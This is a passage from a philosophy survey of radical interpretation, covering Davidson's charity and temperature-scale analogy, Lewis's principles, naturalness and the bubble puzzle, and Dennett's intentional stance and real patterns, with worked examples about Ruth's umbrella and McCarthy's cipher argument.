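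Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, objects that this argument moves too quickly from what an interpreter has to assume to what minds are like. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states could agree that Davidson's interpreter couldn't interpret a wildly confused creature, and still say that it has beliefs she can't discover. Ellis argues that Davidson's reasons for rejecting this possibility already assume that interpretation reveals what beliefs are. Holism gives Davidson some independent support, since it is about what beliefs need in order to have content. But it shows only that a belief about rain needs other beliefs. Davidson needs a further argument to show that most of them must be true, or reasonable by our standards.

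Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked holism itself in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If the content of a belief depended on all of a person's other beliefs, then Ruth and her neighbour, who are bound to disagree about something, would have no beliefs in common. Ruth would also change all her beliefs whenever she learned anything new. This would threaten psychology, because even a generalization like "people who expect rain tend to take umbrellas" requires that many people can have the same expectation. Fodor and Lepore thought holists had made a simple mistake in reasoning. Perhaps nobody can have a belief about rain without having some other beliefs, but it doesn't follow that there are particular beliefs everyone who thinks about rain must have, let alone that all of someone's beliefs affect the content of this one.

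Davidson replied to such worries that holism doesn't stop people communicating, because they are similar enough in what they notice and distinguish. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, also quotes Davidson's remark that his holism is "mainly a logical constraint", which suggests something weaker than the view that every belief affects every other. A weaker holism avoids the worst consequences and is still enough for the argument about rain, which needs a body of shared beliefs, not complete agreement. But Davidson then needs an account of when two people's beliefs are similar enough to count as the same, and he didn't give a precise one.

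Fodor and Lepore also asked why we should expect a radical interpreter to succeed with so little evidence. Real linguists already know a lot about human languages, and children may be born expecting languages to have a certain kind of grammar. If facts that Davidson keeps from his interpreter help determine what Kurt means, then her inability to choose between two interpretations shows only that she needed more evidence. Chomsky made essentially the same complaint against Quine, and it is a serious problem for anyone who infers indeterminacy from what the interpreter can't settle.

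### Errors that everyone shares

Interpreters who apply charity judge truth by their own beliefs, so they can't detect a mistake that they share with the person they are interpreting. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour both think that rain is "due" after two dry weeks. When she takes her umbrella, he finds this sensible and ascribes to her a high credence in rain and a mild dislike of getting wet. A meteorologist next door, who knows that rain is unlikely, might assume that Ruth knows it too and conclude that she can't bear to get wet. Both interpretations are charitable, and they differ because the neighbour and the meteorologist have different beliefs about the chance of rain.

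Davidson was more concerned with whether people could share errors about almost everything. He imagined an omniscient interpreter, who would have to find that most of our beliefs agreed with hers in order to understand us. Since all her beliefs are true, most of ours would have to be true as well. The argument assumes that she could interpret us, which someone who suspects that we are wrong about almost everything might deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to regret using the example. His argument about causes is better. If our simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them, then most of them can't be wrong. But this applies only to beliefs like "It's raining" on a wet day, and two neighbours could still easily be wrong about when rain is due.

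### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson expected fewer rival interpretations than Quine did, partly because his method requires the interpreter to find ordinary logic in the speaker's language. He also drew a much less sceptical conclusion from them. A reading of 20 degrees Celsius and one of 68 degrees Fahrenheit record the same temperature, and using two scales does not make temperature any less real. In Davidson's view, rival interpretations likewise describe a single pattern in a person's attitudes and behaviour, and what the person means and believes is whatever all the successful interpretations have in common.

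We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. One part of the unified theory has a similar rule. Rabinowicz gives a general formula that turns one set of credences and utilities into others that fit exactly the same preferences among sentences. In one version, we multiply Ruth's credence in each sentence by 1 plus a fifth of the sentence's utility, and divide the utility by the same number.

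| | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Utility of rain | −3 | −7.5 |
| Credence in no rain | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Utility of no rain | 1 | 0.83 |

The weighted average is still 0, and all Ruth's preferences stay the same, provided she originally gave nothing a utility of −5 or less. So if her preferences among sentences are the only evidence, an interpreter can use a fixed formula to redescribe her as fussier and less gloomy.

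Davidson thought this looseness "conceptually and practically appropriate". But credences of 0.25 and 0.1 look like different opinions about the weather, whereas 20°C and 68°F are plainly the same temperature. To keep the comparison with temperature scales, he has to say that we learn nothing from a figure for Ruth's credence until we know which utilities go with it, just as we learn nothing about the temperature from "20" until we know the scale.

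### The man who calls emeralds blue

The comparison is harder to apply when meanings can vary too. Suppose Kurt has moved to England and says, "Emeralds are blue." He may mean blue by "blue" and have a false belief about emeralds, or he may mean green by "blue" and have a true one.

Kurt's remark fits both interpretations. Davidson discussed a similar case, in which someone learning English sees a bull and says, "That's a cow." She may have misapplied the concept of a cow, or correctly applied a concept that covers bulls as well. He saw no way to decide from that sentence alone, and suggested finding out when she assents to "That's an udder". We can ask Kurt about grass and the sky. If he calls grass "blue" too, he probably means green. If he calls grass "green" and the sky "blue", he probably has a false belief about emeralds, especially if he has never seen one. If he then sees an emerald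 in daylight and says, "Oh, it's green," that settles the question for practical purposes.

But suppose he looks at the emerald and still calls it "blue", while calling a leaf of exactly the same shade "green". He may think that emeralds are really blue and only look green, or his word "blue" may apply to emeralds as well as blue things. If he says, "It only looks green," that supports the interpretation that he has a false belief. Davidson thought that people show they understand the difference between truth and error by explaining mistakes in this way. But a determined interpreter could reinterpret "only looks" as well.

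If both interpretations survived all the evidence, Davidson would say that they describe the same pattern. We could list how each interpretation treats every sentence Kurt might utter, and use the list to convert one into the other. But a true temperature reading stays true when we convert it from Celsius to Fahrenheit, whereas this list would include a sentence that is false on one interpretation and true on the other. One interpreter would say that a jeweller could correct Kurt's opinion of emeralds, while the other would say that his opinion is right and the jeweller could only teach him to speak like everyone else.

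Davidson could reply that whether Kurt is mistaken also depends on the choice of interpretation, just as whether it is "over 30 today" depends on the choice of scale. At 20°C, the answer is yes in Fahrenheit and no in Celsius. This reply is consistent, but it fits badly with his view that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that a belief may be wrong, whatever the believer thinks. If Kurt wonders whether he is wrong about emeralds, he isn't asking which interpretation we have chosen.

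## Lewis: physical facts and natural contents narrow the choice

Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences Kurt holds true, but nothing about his brain. If she can't choose between two interpretations, she may have too little evidence. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body is doing, his whole physical history and what he would have done if things had gone differently. From these facts she has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean.

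Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise his question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He wasn't proposing a method, and nobody could do what the interpreter does. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. Quine could have agreed, but he thought that only behaviour was relevant to meaning, whereas Lewis excluded no physical fact in advance.

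Lewis thought that our common-sense theory of people connects the physical facts to the mental ones. This theory consists of platitudes, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. In his view, these platitudes define belief and desire. If some system of states in Karl roughly conforms to them, those states are his beliefs and desires, and if nothing in him does, he has none. So for Lewis a rule like charity is part of what it is to have a belief, not just a convenience for translators. He kept specialist science out of the theory because a principle that only psychologists knew could not define a concept that everyone has.

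### Dividing by the evidence

Lewis listed six principles, of which two matter most. The Rationalization Principle is that the interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reason to move as he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have at least as much expected utility for him as anything else he could have done. Lewis meant bare physical movements, such as Karl's fingers moving along a certain path, because a description like "he signs a cheque" already includes what Karl intends.

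Under Lewis's Principle of Charity, Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, by our standards, since we could hardly use standards we don't hold. Lewis suggested a version that allows for the life Karl has led, which is better than a crude version that would give Karl our own opinions. A single way of learning from evidence should produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. A single set of basic values should also produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. Karl can then have false beliefs if his evidence was misleading. The match is only rough because upbringing also affects how people learn and what they value, such as whether Karl has learned to like raw eel.

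The two principles can separate the gloomy interpretation of Ruth from the fussy one. Offering her heavier umbrellas could reveal only the product of her credence in rain and the disutility of getting wet, which is about 1.8. Lewis's interpreter also knows every forecast Ruth has read and every wet morning she has lived through. If someone who learns roughly as we do would have a credence of 0.6 given that evidence, getting wet has a disutility of 1.8 ÷ 0.6 = 3 for her. If the evidence supports a credence of only 0.1, the disutility is 18. The calculation assumes that Ruth learns as we do. If she distrusts forecasts for no reason, the interpreter can conclude this only if something else in her behaviour outweighs that assumption.

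The other four principles are about language:

- **Truthfulness.** Karl and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to shout it unless there is one.
- **Generativity.** A finite and fairly simple set of rules should yield the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- **Manifestation.** What Karl is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
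- **Triangle.** Karl's beliefs and desires should come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to settle a person's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as just more behaviour to explain, and then interpret their language. He thought Davidson relied too much on what people say. The narrower problem of assigning meanings to the sentences someone holds true might be badly indeterminate, even if the whole problem of interpretation is not. For example, Kurt's remark that emeralds are blue fitted two interpretations. But suppose he needs a stone to match a green dress, and somebody offers him a closed box that he knows contains an emerald. He probably has a false belief about emeralds if he refuses it, and probably means green by "blue" if he takes it.

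### The compulsive thief and the Credo

Lewis accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. He concluded from Quine's examples that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts, so he left it indeterminate whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. He also thought that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, and several compromises are equally good. His example was a compulsive thief with confused desires. An interpreter could ascribe a strong desire for the things he steals, which explains the thefts but makes his values strange, or ascribe ordinary values, which leaves the thefts hard to explain.

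Lewis rejected a third kind, in which two interpretations satisfy every principle perfectly but differ about what Karl believes or wants. He wrote that anyone who proved that the known principles allowed this would have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this his "Credo". Elliott (2023) notes in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis offered no proof of it.

By itself, the Credo is a statement of faith, worded so that no counterexample could refute it, but Lewis's view of common sense gives it some support. If common sense defines belief, and an interpretation is clearly absurd by common sense, then something in common sense must exclude it, even if nobody has written that part down yet. Lewis later called it a "Moorean fact" that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation, after the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands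 than of any premise in a sceptic's argument. This is a good reason to reject interpretations that everyone finds absurd, but it doesn't help with questions that common sense leaves open, such as whether Ruth's credence in rain is 0.6 or 0.55.

Lewis was less strict in a postscript to the paper's reprint in *Philosophical Papers* (1983). He said that if several ways of interpreting people tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. We could then credit Karl only with the attitudes that all of them assign or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns.

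### Banknotes on a seesaw

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis used a principle he called fit to construct the kind of case that the Credo was meant to rule out. An interpretation assigns two numbers to every possible world, or complete way things could be: the person's credence in that world before she has any evidence, and its utility for her. When evidence arrives, she drops the worlds it rules out and raises her credences in the rest in proportion. The interpretation fits her if, whatever evidence she received, she would then do something that has the highest expected utility by those numbers. Fit therefore covers everything she would do in situations that never arise, so it is a much harder test than matching what Ruth did with her umbrella.

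Lewis called two worlds equivalent if the person gets the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Fit depends only on her total credence in each group of equivalent worlds and on the group's average utility. An interpreter can therefore swap the credences and utilities of two equivalent worlds without changing the fit.

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops this into what he calls the bubble puzzle. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. On the ordinary interpretation, he wants to be rich and thinks the world is normal. On the bubble interpretation, he is nearly certain that the world is normal in a region around him and that nothing exists outside it, and he wants to be rich in a world like that.

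The numbers below are invented. Each credence is how likely Karl thinks that kind of world is, given that he acts in that way.

| | Ordinary: credence | Ordinary: utility | Bubble: credence | Bubble: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits it, normal world | 0.99 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hits it, bubble world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 10 |
| **Expected utility of hitting it** | | **9.9** | | **9.9** |
| Doesn't hit it, normal world | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
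| Doesn't hit it, bubble world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| **Expected utility of not hitting it** | | **0.99** | | **0.99** |

More evidence won't help. The bubble includes everything that affects Karl's senses and everything he does, so any observation rules out both a normal world and its bubble twin or neither, and the odds between the twins never change. If Karl looks through a telescope, the same light enters it in both. The ordinary and bubble interpretations of Karl therefore predict the same choices after any evidence, unlike the gloomy and fussy interpretations of Ruth. If fit were the only principle, there would be no fact about whether anyone thinks about distant stars or only about a bubble in which it is as if there were stars.

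Williams found that the argument depends on a particular theory of rational choice. The table uses Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an action's expected utility depends on how likely each outcome is given that the person does it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, in which expected utility depends on what the person believes the action would bring about. Swapping two worlds can change those beliefs, so Lewis's original argument fails on his own theory of choice. Williams describes ways to extend the argument, however, so this flaw alone doesn't resolve the puzzle.

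### Soup, mud and grue

Following his Credo, Lewis looked for more constraints and found them in what common sense treats as reasonable to believe or want. In one of his examples, which Schwarz (2006) explains in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Mary orders mushroom soup. We could explain her order by saying that she wants soup, or that she wants a saucer of mud and thinks ordering soup is the way to get one. Lewis held that wanting a saucer of mud for no further reason would be unintelligible. Common sense also counts some worlds as implausible before there is any evidence, which excludes the bubble interpretation. These presumptions can be overridden, since someone might want mud if she thought it would cure her.

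Lewis also limits the contents that beliefs and desires can have. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and examined before a certain date, or else blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expected all emeralds to be grue would expect those not examined before the date to be blue. Her bets might reveal this expectation, but an interpreter could instead explain them by ascribing an equally odd desire. Lewis's example of an odd desire is wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting to live for an even number of weeks.

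Lewis excluded such contents by appealing to naturalness, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity among things. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not. On his view, if two interpretations fit equally well, the one with the more natural contents is correct. He used the same preference for natural contents to answer Saul Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes it true that someone means addition rather than a rule that differs from it for large numbers.

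For Lewis, part of what makes a belief a belief about green is that green is a natural thing to have beliefs about. He insisted that this preference for natural properties is not a discovery about human psychology. We can't first find out what people think about and then observe that they mostly think about natural properties, because the problem of interpretation has no solution until we favour natural properties. His argument assumes that people's thoughts have fairly determinate contents, and concludes that naturalness must help to determine them. Someone who doubted the assumption would have no reason to accept the conclusion, so naturalness can't be used as independent support for the Credo.

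### Putnam's argument and reference magnets

Lewis also used naturalness against an argument about language that Hilary Putnam published in 1980. Putnam argued that if the only requirement on what our words refer to is that they make our best final theory of the world true, then almost any world would make it true. For example, the theory that there is one cat and two dogs, and that the cat is heavier than each dog, can be made true in a world that contains only a teacup, a planet and an eyelash. "Cat" would refer to the eyelash, "dog" would refer to the teacup and the planet, and "heavier than" would stand for the relation that holds only between the eyelash and each of the other two, in that order. Any consistent theory can be made true in this way if the world has enough things in it, so our final theory could not be false.

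Lewis replied that some things are more eligible than others for words to refer to. Nothing natural unites the teacup with the planet, and no natural relation holds between just those pairs of things, so this is a bad interpretation and the theory may be false after all. Putnam had already objected that any such requirement is just more theory, in words that themselves need interpreting. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to *conform* to the requirement, not just make a sentence about it true. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds this reply wholly persuasive. But he doubts that Lewis could extend the solution from words to thoughts without assuming that people think in an inner language, which Lewis did not want to assume.

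"Reference magnetism" is the idea that natural properties attract our words. Philosophers usually credit it to Lewis, but Schwarz argues that Lewis never held it. In Lewis's theory, a sentence gets its meaning from conventions, which depend on what speakers believe, want and expect of each other. Naturalness helps to determine those attitudes and affects words only through them. On this reading, Lewis was showing how Putnam could escape his own paradox while warning that Putnam should have started with attitudes rather than language. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree, citing Lewis's letters. In his reply, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz maintains his view but admits that one of Lewis's later footnotes counts against it.

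Schwarz's more important doubt is whether naturalness is needed at all. A saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of soup, so naturalness can't be what makes Mary's craving unintelligible. And if common sense already excludes a basic desire for mud, it surely excludes a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Schwarz would replace the general rule favoring natural contents with many specific ones about what people don't want or expect. He would do the same with the rule that others share *our* basic desires, because a theory that explains what it is to have a desire can't take ours for granted. His proposal fits how people judge such cases. But nobody has written out the long list of rules it needs, and without that list we have to trust that common sense excludes every perverse interpretation a philosopher could construct.

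### The faulty calculator

In the 1983 postscript, Lewis also decided that he had been too individualistic in looking only at Karl to explain what makes Karl's beliefs what they are. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain state of the hardware stores the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state normally causes. If a fault in one calculator gave the state different effects, we would still say that it has the number in register 17, even though nothing about that machine by itself would lead us to interpret the state that way. Similarly, a state of Karl's may count as the belief that he is a fool because it normally plays the role of that belief in human beings, even if it doesn't in him.

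Elliott thinks that readers who rely on the 1974 paper often miss this and take Lewis to mean that Karl's beliefs are whatever would best explain Karl's behaviour. Lewis rejected that view as a kind of behaviourism and called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires", which he took to be inner states that cause what people do. So two people who would behave alike in every situation could still have different beliefs, if they were in different inner states that normally play different roles. The state of Ruth's brain therefore helps determine whether she is gloomy or fussy. This doesn't solve the bubble puzzle, though, because an interpreter could apply the bubble interpretation to all human beings at once.

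On Lewis's view, what Ruth believes depends on how other people's brains work, which seems odd. Lewis shared that intuition, and defended his view as a compromise between it and the thought that a mental state can sometimes fail to play its usual role. It may also be unclear which kind a person belongs to, and Lewis accepted that this could leave her attitudes indeterminate.

### How much like us is Karl?

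The American philosopher and artist Adrian Piper objects to both of Lewis's main principles in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. Charity assumes that Karl shares our basic values, but Piper doubts that this is true even of people in neighbouring voting districts, and points to how common xenophobia is. An interpreter who assumes that Karl is basically like her will miss the differences that made him hard to understand. Against Rationalization, she cites neurosis, weakness of will and impulsive behaviour as evidence that people don't maximise utility. Piper argues that if Lewis weakened the principles enough to allow for all these cases, any behaviour would confirm them.

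Elliott's reading answers part of this. On that reading, Lewis took it as common sense that people are rational enough to make sense but still make mistakes. The correct interpretation therefore doesn't make Karl as rational as possible, and an interpretation that made him a perfect reasoner would be a bad one. Weak principles can also help us choose between interpretations. The presumption against bubble worlds favours the ordinary interpretation over the bubble one, even though both explain all of Karl's behaviour equally well.

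Piper's point about values is harder to answer. Suppose again that the heaviest umbrella Ruth would carry implies that her credence in rain times her disutility of getting wet is 1.8, and that her evidence would support any credence from 0.1 to 0.6. An interpreter who minds getting wet only a little will assign Ruth a credence of 0.6 and a disutility of 3. One who hates getting wet will assign her a credence of 0.1 and a disutility of 18. Each is charitable by her own standards, and Lewis's "roughly" does not specify how far Ruth's values may differ from theirs.

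### Fixing perception and choice first

Williams developed his own version of Lewis's approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). In a *Book Symposium* on it, Pautz calls the theory "multistage interpretationism" and illustrates it with Sally, a prehuman ancestor without language. As Elliott describes the theory, an interpreter first establishes what a subject perceives and which options she is choosing between, without mentioning her beliefs and desires, and only then looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of her choices. The order matters because an interpreter who can adjust Sally's options along with her beliefs has one more way to make a bad interpretation fit.

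Elliott objects that options are hard to identify without beliefs. On an interpretation he takes from Williams, a woman is always certain that there is only one thing she can do, and then does it. Any behaviour is rational for someone with only one option, so Rationalization can never rule this interpretation out. Lewis could reject it because nobody who learned sensibly from an ordinary life would believe this. Williams can't give that reason, since he has to know her options before he considers her beliefs. Elliott thinks it is better to let options, perceptions, beliefs and desires all constrain one another, as they do in Lewis's theory.

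Both approaches need a presumption about what it is reasonable to believe. In the 2016 paper, Williams assumed that the interpreter already knew everything Karl perceives and every option he chooses between, and the bubble interpretation still fitted.

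## Dennett: beliefs are real patterns, and two readings may tie

Lewis hoped that enough principles would leave only one correct interpretation of Karl. Daniel Dennett judged an interpretation mainly by how well it predicts what someone will do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that if ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing lets us reliably predict its behaviour, then it really has those beliefs and desires. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. Dennett also considered himself a mild realist, because whether the predictions come true is an objective fact.

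### Three ways to predict a chess computer

If you are playing chess against a computer, you can try to predict its next move in different ways. From the physical stance, you would work out the state of every circuit and apply the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, you ignore what the machine is made of and assume that it works as its designers intended. If you know its program, you can follow the instructions until you reach a move. People take the same stance towards an alarm clock when they predict that it will ring at seven without knowing what is inside. If the clock has been pumped full of liquid helium, they need the physical stance to predict what it will do.

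From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win. If you have left a knight undefended, but taking it would later lose the computer a rook, you predict that it will leave the knight alone. This prediction is risky because the program may play badly, but you can make it in seconds. Even when several moves look sensible, you can usually rule out most of the legal ones.

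In Dennett's account, you make an intentional prediction by first treating something as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe, given its situation. As a first rule, you credit it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Next you work out what it ought to want, starting with basic desires such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. Then you predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. If Ruth has just heard a forecast of rain and, like most people, would rather stay dry, you would predict that she will take her umbrella.

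False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation, such as that a trusted friend misled the person. Dennett started by assuming perfect rationality and lowered the standard only as far as he had to. People who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs may fall so far short of rationality that there is no fact about exactly what they believe.

### What a perfect physicist would miss

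The philosopher Robert Nozick worried that this makes belief depend on who is watching. Martians who could predict everything we do from the physics of our particles would not need to ascribe beliefs to us, so perhaps from their point of view we would have none.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see what all those movements have in common don't understand what happened.

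In another of his examples, Mrs Gardner answers the phone and repeats aloud that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears this predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including how the car slows down at a junction and avoids a collision. If the Martian knew nothing about beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to it.

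Successful prediction isn't quite enough, however. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew it would stay where it was, and we invented the belief and desire to match.

### Bars in the noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say what makes a pattern real, starting with an example much simpler than a person. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, making five black bars, but a computer changed some of the dots at random. One frame is almost perfect. In two others a quarter of the dots are wrong, though the bars are still visible. The noisiest frame looks completely random.

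His test is how long a message must be to give someone an exact copy of a frame. Reporting whether each dot is black or white takes 900 bits, one per dot. If only nine dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and then list the exceptions, which takes about ten bits for each exception, or about 90 for the list. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, such a list would take more than 900 bits, but a more efficient code needs only about 730. If half are wrong, knowing about the bars saves nothing. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if a description shorter than the full list can reproduce them, whether or not anyone has found that description.

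McAllister (2011), in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?*, argues that any data set exhibits every possible pattern with some amount of noise, and that the amount doesn't matter. We could describe Dennett's bars as alternating single black and white dots, with half of the dots wrong, but this description wouldn't shorten the message, and nobody could make money by betting on it. So the amount of noise matters to anyone who wants to predict something.

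Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it will stay as it is. Otherwise it will be off. By applying this rule to every cell, we can predict the grid's future perfectly.

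Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a five-cell shape that reappears a little further along the diagonal every four ticks. Another shape, the eater, can destroy a glider and then repair itself. Gliders don't appear in the rule, and no cell ever moves, but people who think in terms of gliders can predict a lot without checking each cell. They will sometimes be wrong, because stray debris can break a glider.

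Mathematicians have shown that such objects could form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. One estimate for a version that could also copy itself is about ten trillion cells. Predicting its next move cell by cell would mean tracking trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one. We can see every cell and know the only law, so nothing about this player is hidden. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are likewise patterns in what a thing does and would do, which we can see only from the intentional stance.

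### Two bettors who both get rich

If a pattern is real because it helps us predict, the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as the bars, and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown's pattern takes more work to apply but is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

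Suppose they win or lose £1 on each bet and Jones is wrong 25 per cent of the time. On average, Jones makes 50p a bet and Brown makes 90p. But if Jones can place two bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones makes £1 while Brown makes 90p. Brown can claim to have the more accurate pattern, and Jones can answer that betting on an illusion would not make money. Which pattern is better depends on practical matters, such as how much mistakes cost and how much time there is to calculate.

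This case is fairly harmless, because Jones could admit that Brown has found more order, just as engineers who use Newton's physics know that Einstein's is more accurate. In Dennett's more troubling case, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they simplify her in different ways, so they sometimes make different predictions, and each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. At one point Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

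If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better, but Dennett denied that this follows. Jones can treat the failure as noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. A close enough look at her just before her death would have favoured Brown's prediction, but both interpreters had chosen to ignore such detail so they could predict her quickly. Over the long run their records may be equally good, and their failures may show no pattern that would help either improve.

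Dennett concluded that no deeper fact would make one of them right about what Ella really believes. On his view, having a belief means that the most predictive interpretation of you includes it. If two interpretations tie as the most predictive, neither is uniquely right unless sentences in Ella's brain settle the matter, as Jerry Fodor thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett as still maintaining in 2018 that there can always be "a tie for first".

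Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett called the analogy flawed, because Brown and Jones would bet differently on what Ella does next, whereas people who use different temperature scales agree about the weather. He therefore thought indeterminacy was more serious than Davidson did. He also described two people who agree about everything a machine will do but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett held that the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

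A third bettor who knew both interpretations of Ella could probably beat Brown and Jones by betting heavily when they agreed and staying out when they didn't. So her behaviour may contain more order than either of them has found. But the third bettor doesn't ascribe a single set of beliefs and desires to Ella, and so can win without showing whether Brown or Jones is right about her.

### Why ties should be rare

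Dennett expected few cases like Ella's. In 1981 he wrote that radically different but equally good interpretations were "practically negligible" for human beings. A simple thermostat is easy to reinterpret. We might say it believes the room is too cold, but if we connected it to other equipment, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer alternative interpretations that fit, and people have far more connections to the world than any thermostat.

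Dennett credited the computer scientist John McCarthy with a comparison to codes, which McCarthy (1986) set out in a letter to him. Suppose someone has disguised an English message by replacing each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. With so many, we can read almost anything into a three-letter message, which could spell "cat" or "dog". But most strings of letters aren't English, so each extra letter rules out more of the keys.

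In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long a message has to be before only one solution is likely to make sense. McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, gives the formula:

U = log₂ K / R

Here U is the length in letters, K is the number of possible keys, and R is the redundancy of the language, or how much its spelling and grammar restrict each letter. For this kind of cipher, log₂ K is about 88, and the redundancy of English is roughly 3.2 bits per letter, so U is about 28 letters. By 40 letters, the chance of an unrelated second solution is around one in a trillion.

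Philosophers sometimes imagine a chemistry book that can also be read as a novel in another language. McCarthy thought such a book was about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to move away from his nose. He expected even a reasonably complex robot to have only one interpretation.

Dennett made a similar point with a crossword that has two solutions, where nothing makes either one correct over the other. *on the nature of purpose*, a commentary on his letters to the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, quotes the example. Such puzzles exist, but even a simple one is hard to compose. Dennett asked Rosenberg to imagine doing the same for everything people have ever said, producing two equally good translation programs that disagreed.

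In a passage from *Intuition Pumps*, reproduced in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), Dennett accepted that global ties between radically different interpretations are extremely unlikely. But he denied that this is because people have real meanings in their heads. In his view, an interpretation is correct because it fits a huge number of ordinary facts about how someone behaves and would behave. If a second one fitted them all equally well, no deeper facts would settle which was correct.

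### Dead or strong

The calculation for ciphers is about solutions that differ almost everywhere. McCarthy allowed for examples where the interpretation is fixed "except for some minor detail". He also gave Dennett a French cipher with two solutions and told him only one of them, "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). The letter m appears only once in this solution and f doesn't appear at all, so the cipher could equally well mean "Le prisonnier est *fort*" (the prisoner is strong). The two solutions agree on 29 letters out of 30, but they disagree about whether the prisoner is dead, which is more than a minor detail.

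A person's desires can be open in the same way. If one of Ruth's desires would affect only a single choice in her life, we might learn nothing about it from the rest of her behaviour. More text would help with the cipher, because if the message went on to mention the prisoner's mother, the second solution would turn "mère" into "fère", which isn't a French word. More behaviour helps only if it is of the right kind. We couldn't tell whether Ruth is gloomy or fussy by watching her take her umbrella on a hundred more mornings with the same forecast.

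McCarthy's other exception was for problems with some symmetry. An electronic gate that produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a low voltage does. The bubble interpretation of Karl resembles this second reading of the gate, because we can construct it from the ordinary interpretation by following a rule. McCarthy's argument shows that a second interpretation is very unlikely to exist by coincidence, so it doesn't rule out one constructed this way.

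### Bennett and Millikan

Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles which of two beliefs an animal has, we shouldn't say that one of them is right but unknowable. But he thinks Dennett makes interpretation look too much like guesswork. Bennett would ascribe beliefs and desires only where they bring together behaviour that has nothing else in common, a requirement he calls the unity condition. An animal that runs, swims, climbs and digs for food, in response to many different sights and smells, meets this condition, but a sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical doesn't, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. Bennett thinks this is why people object to saying that thermostats have beliefs.

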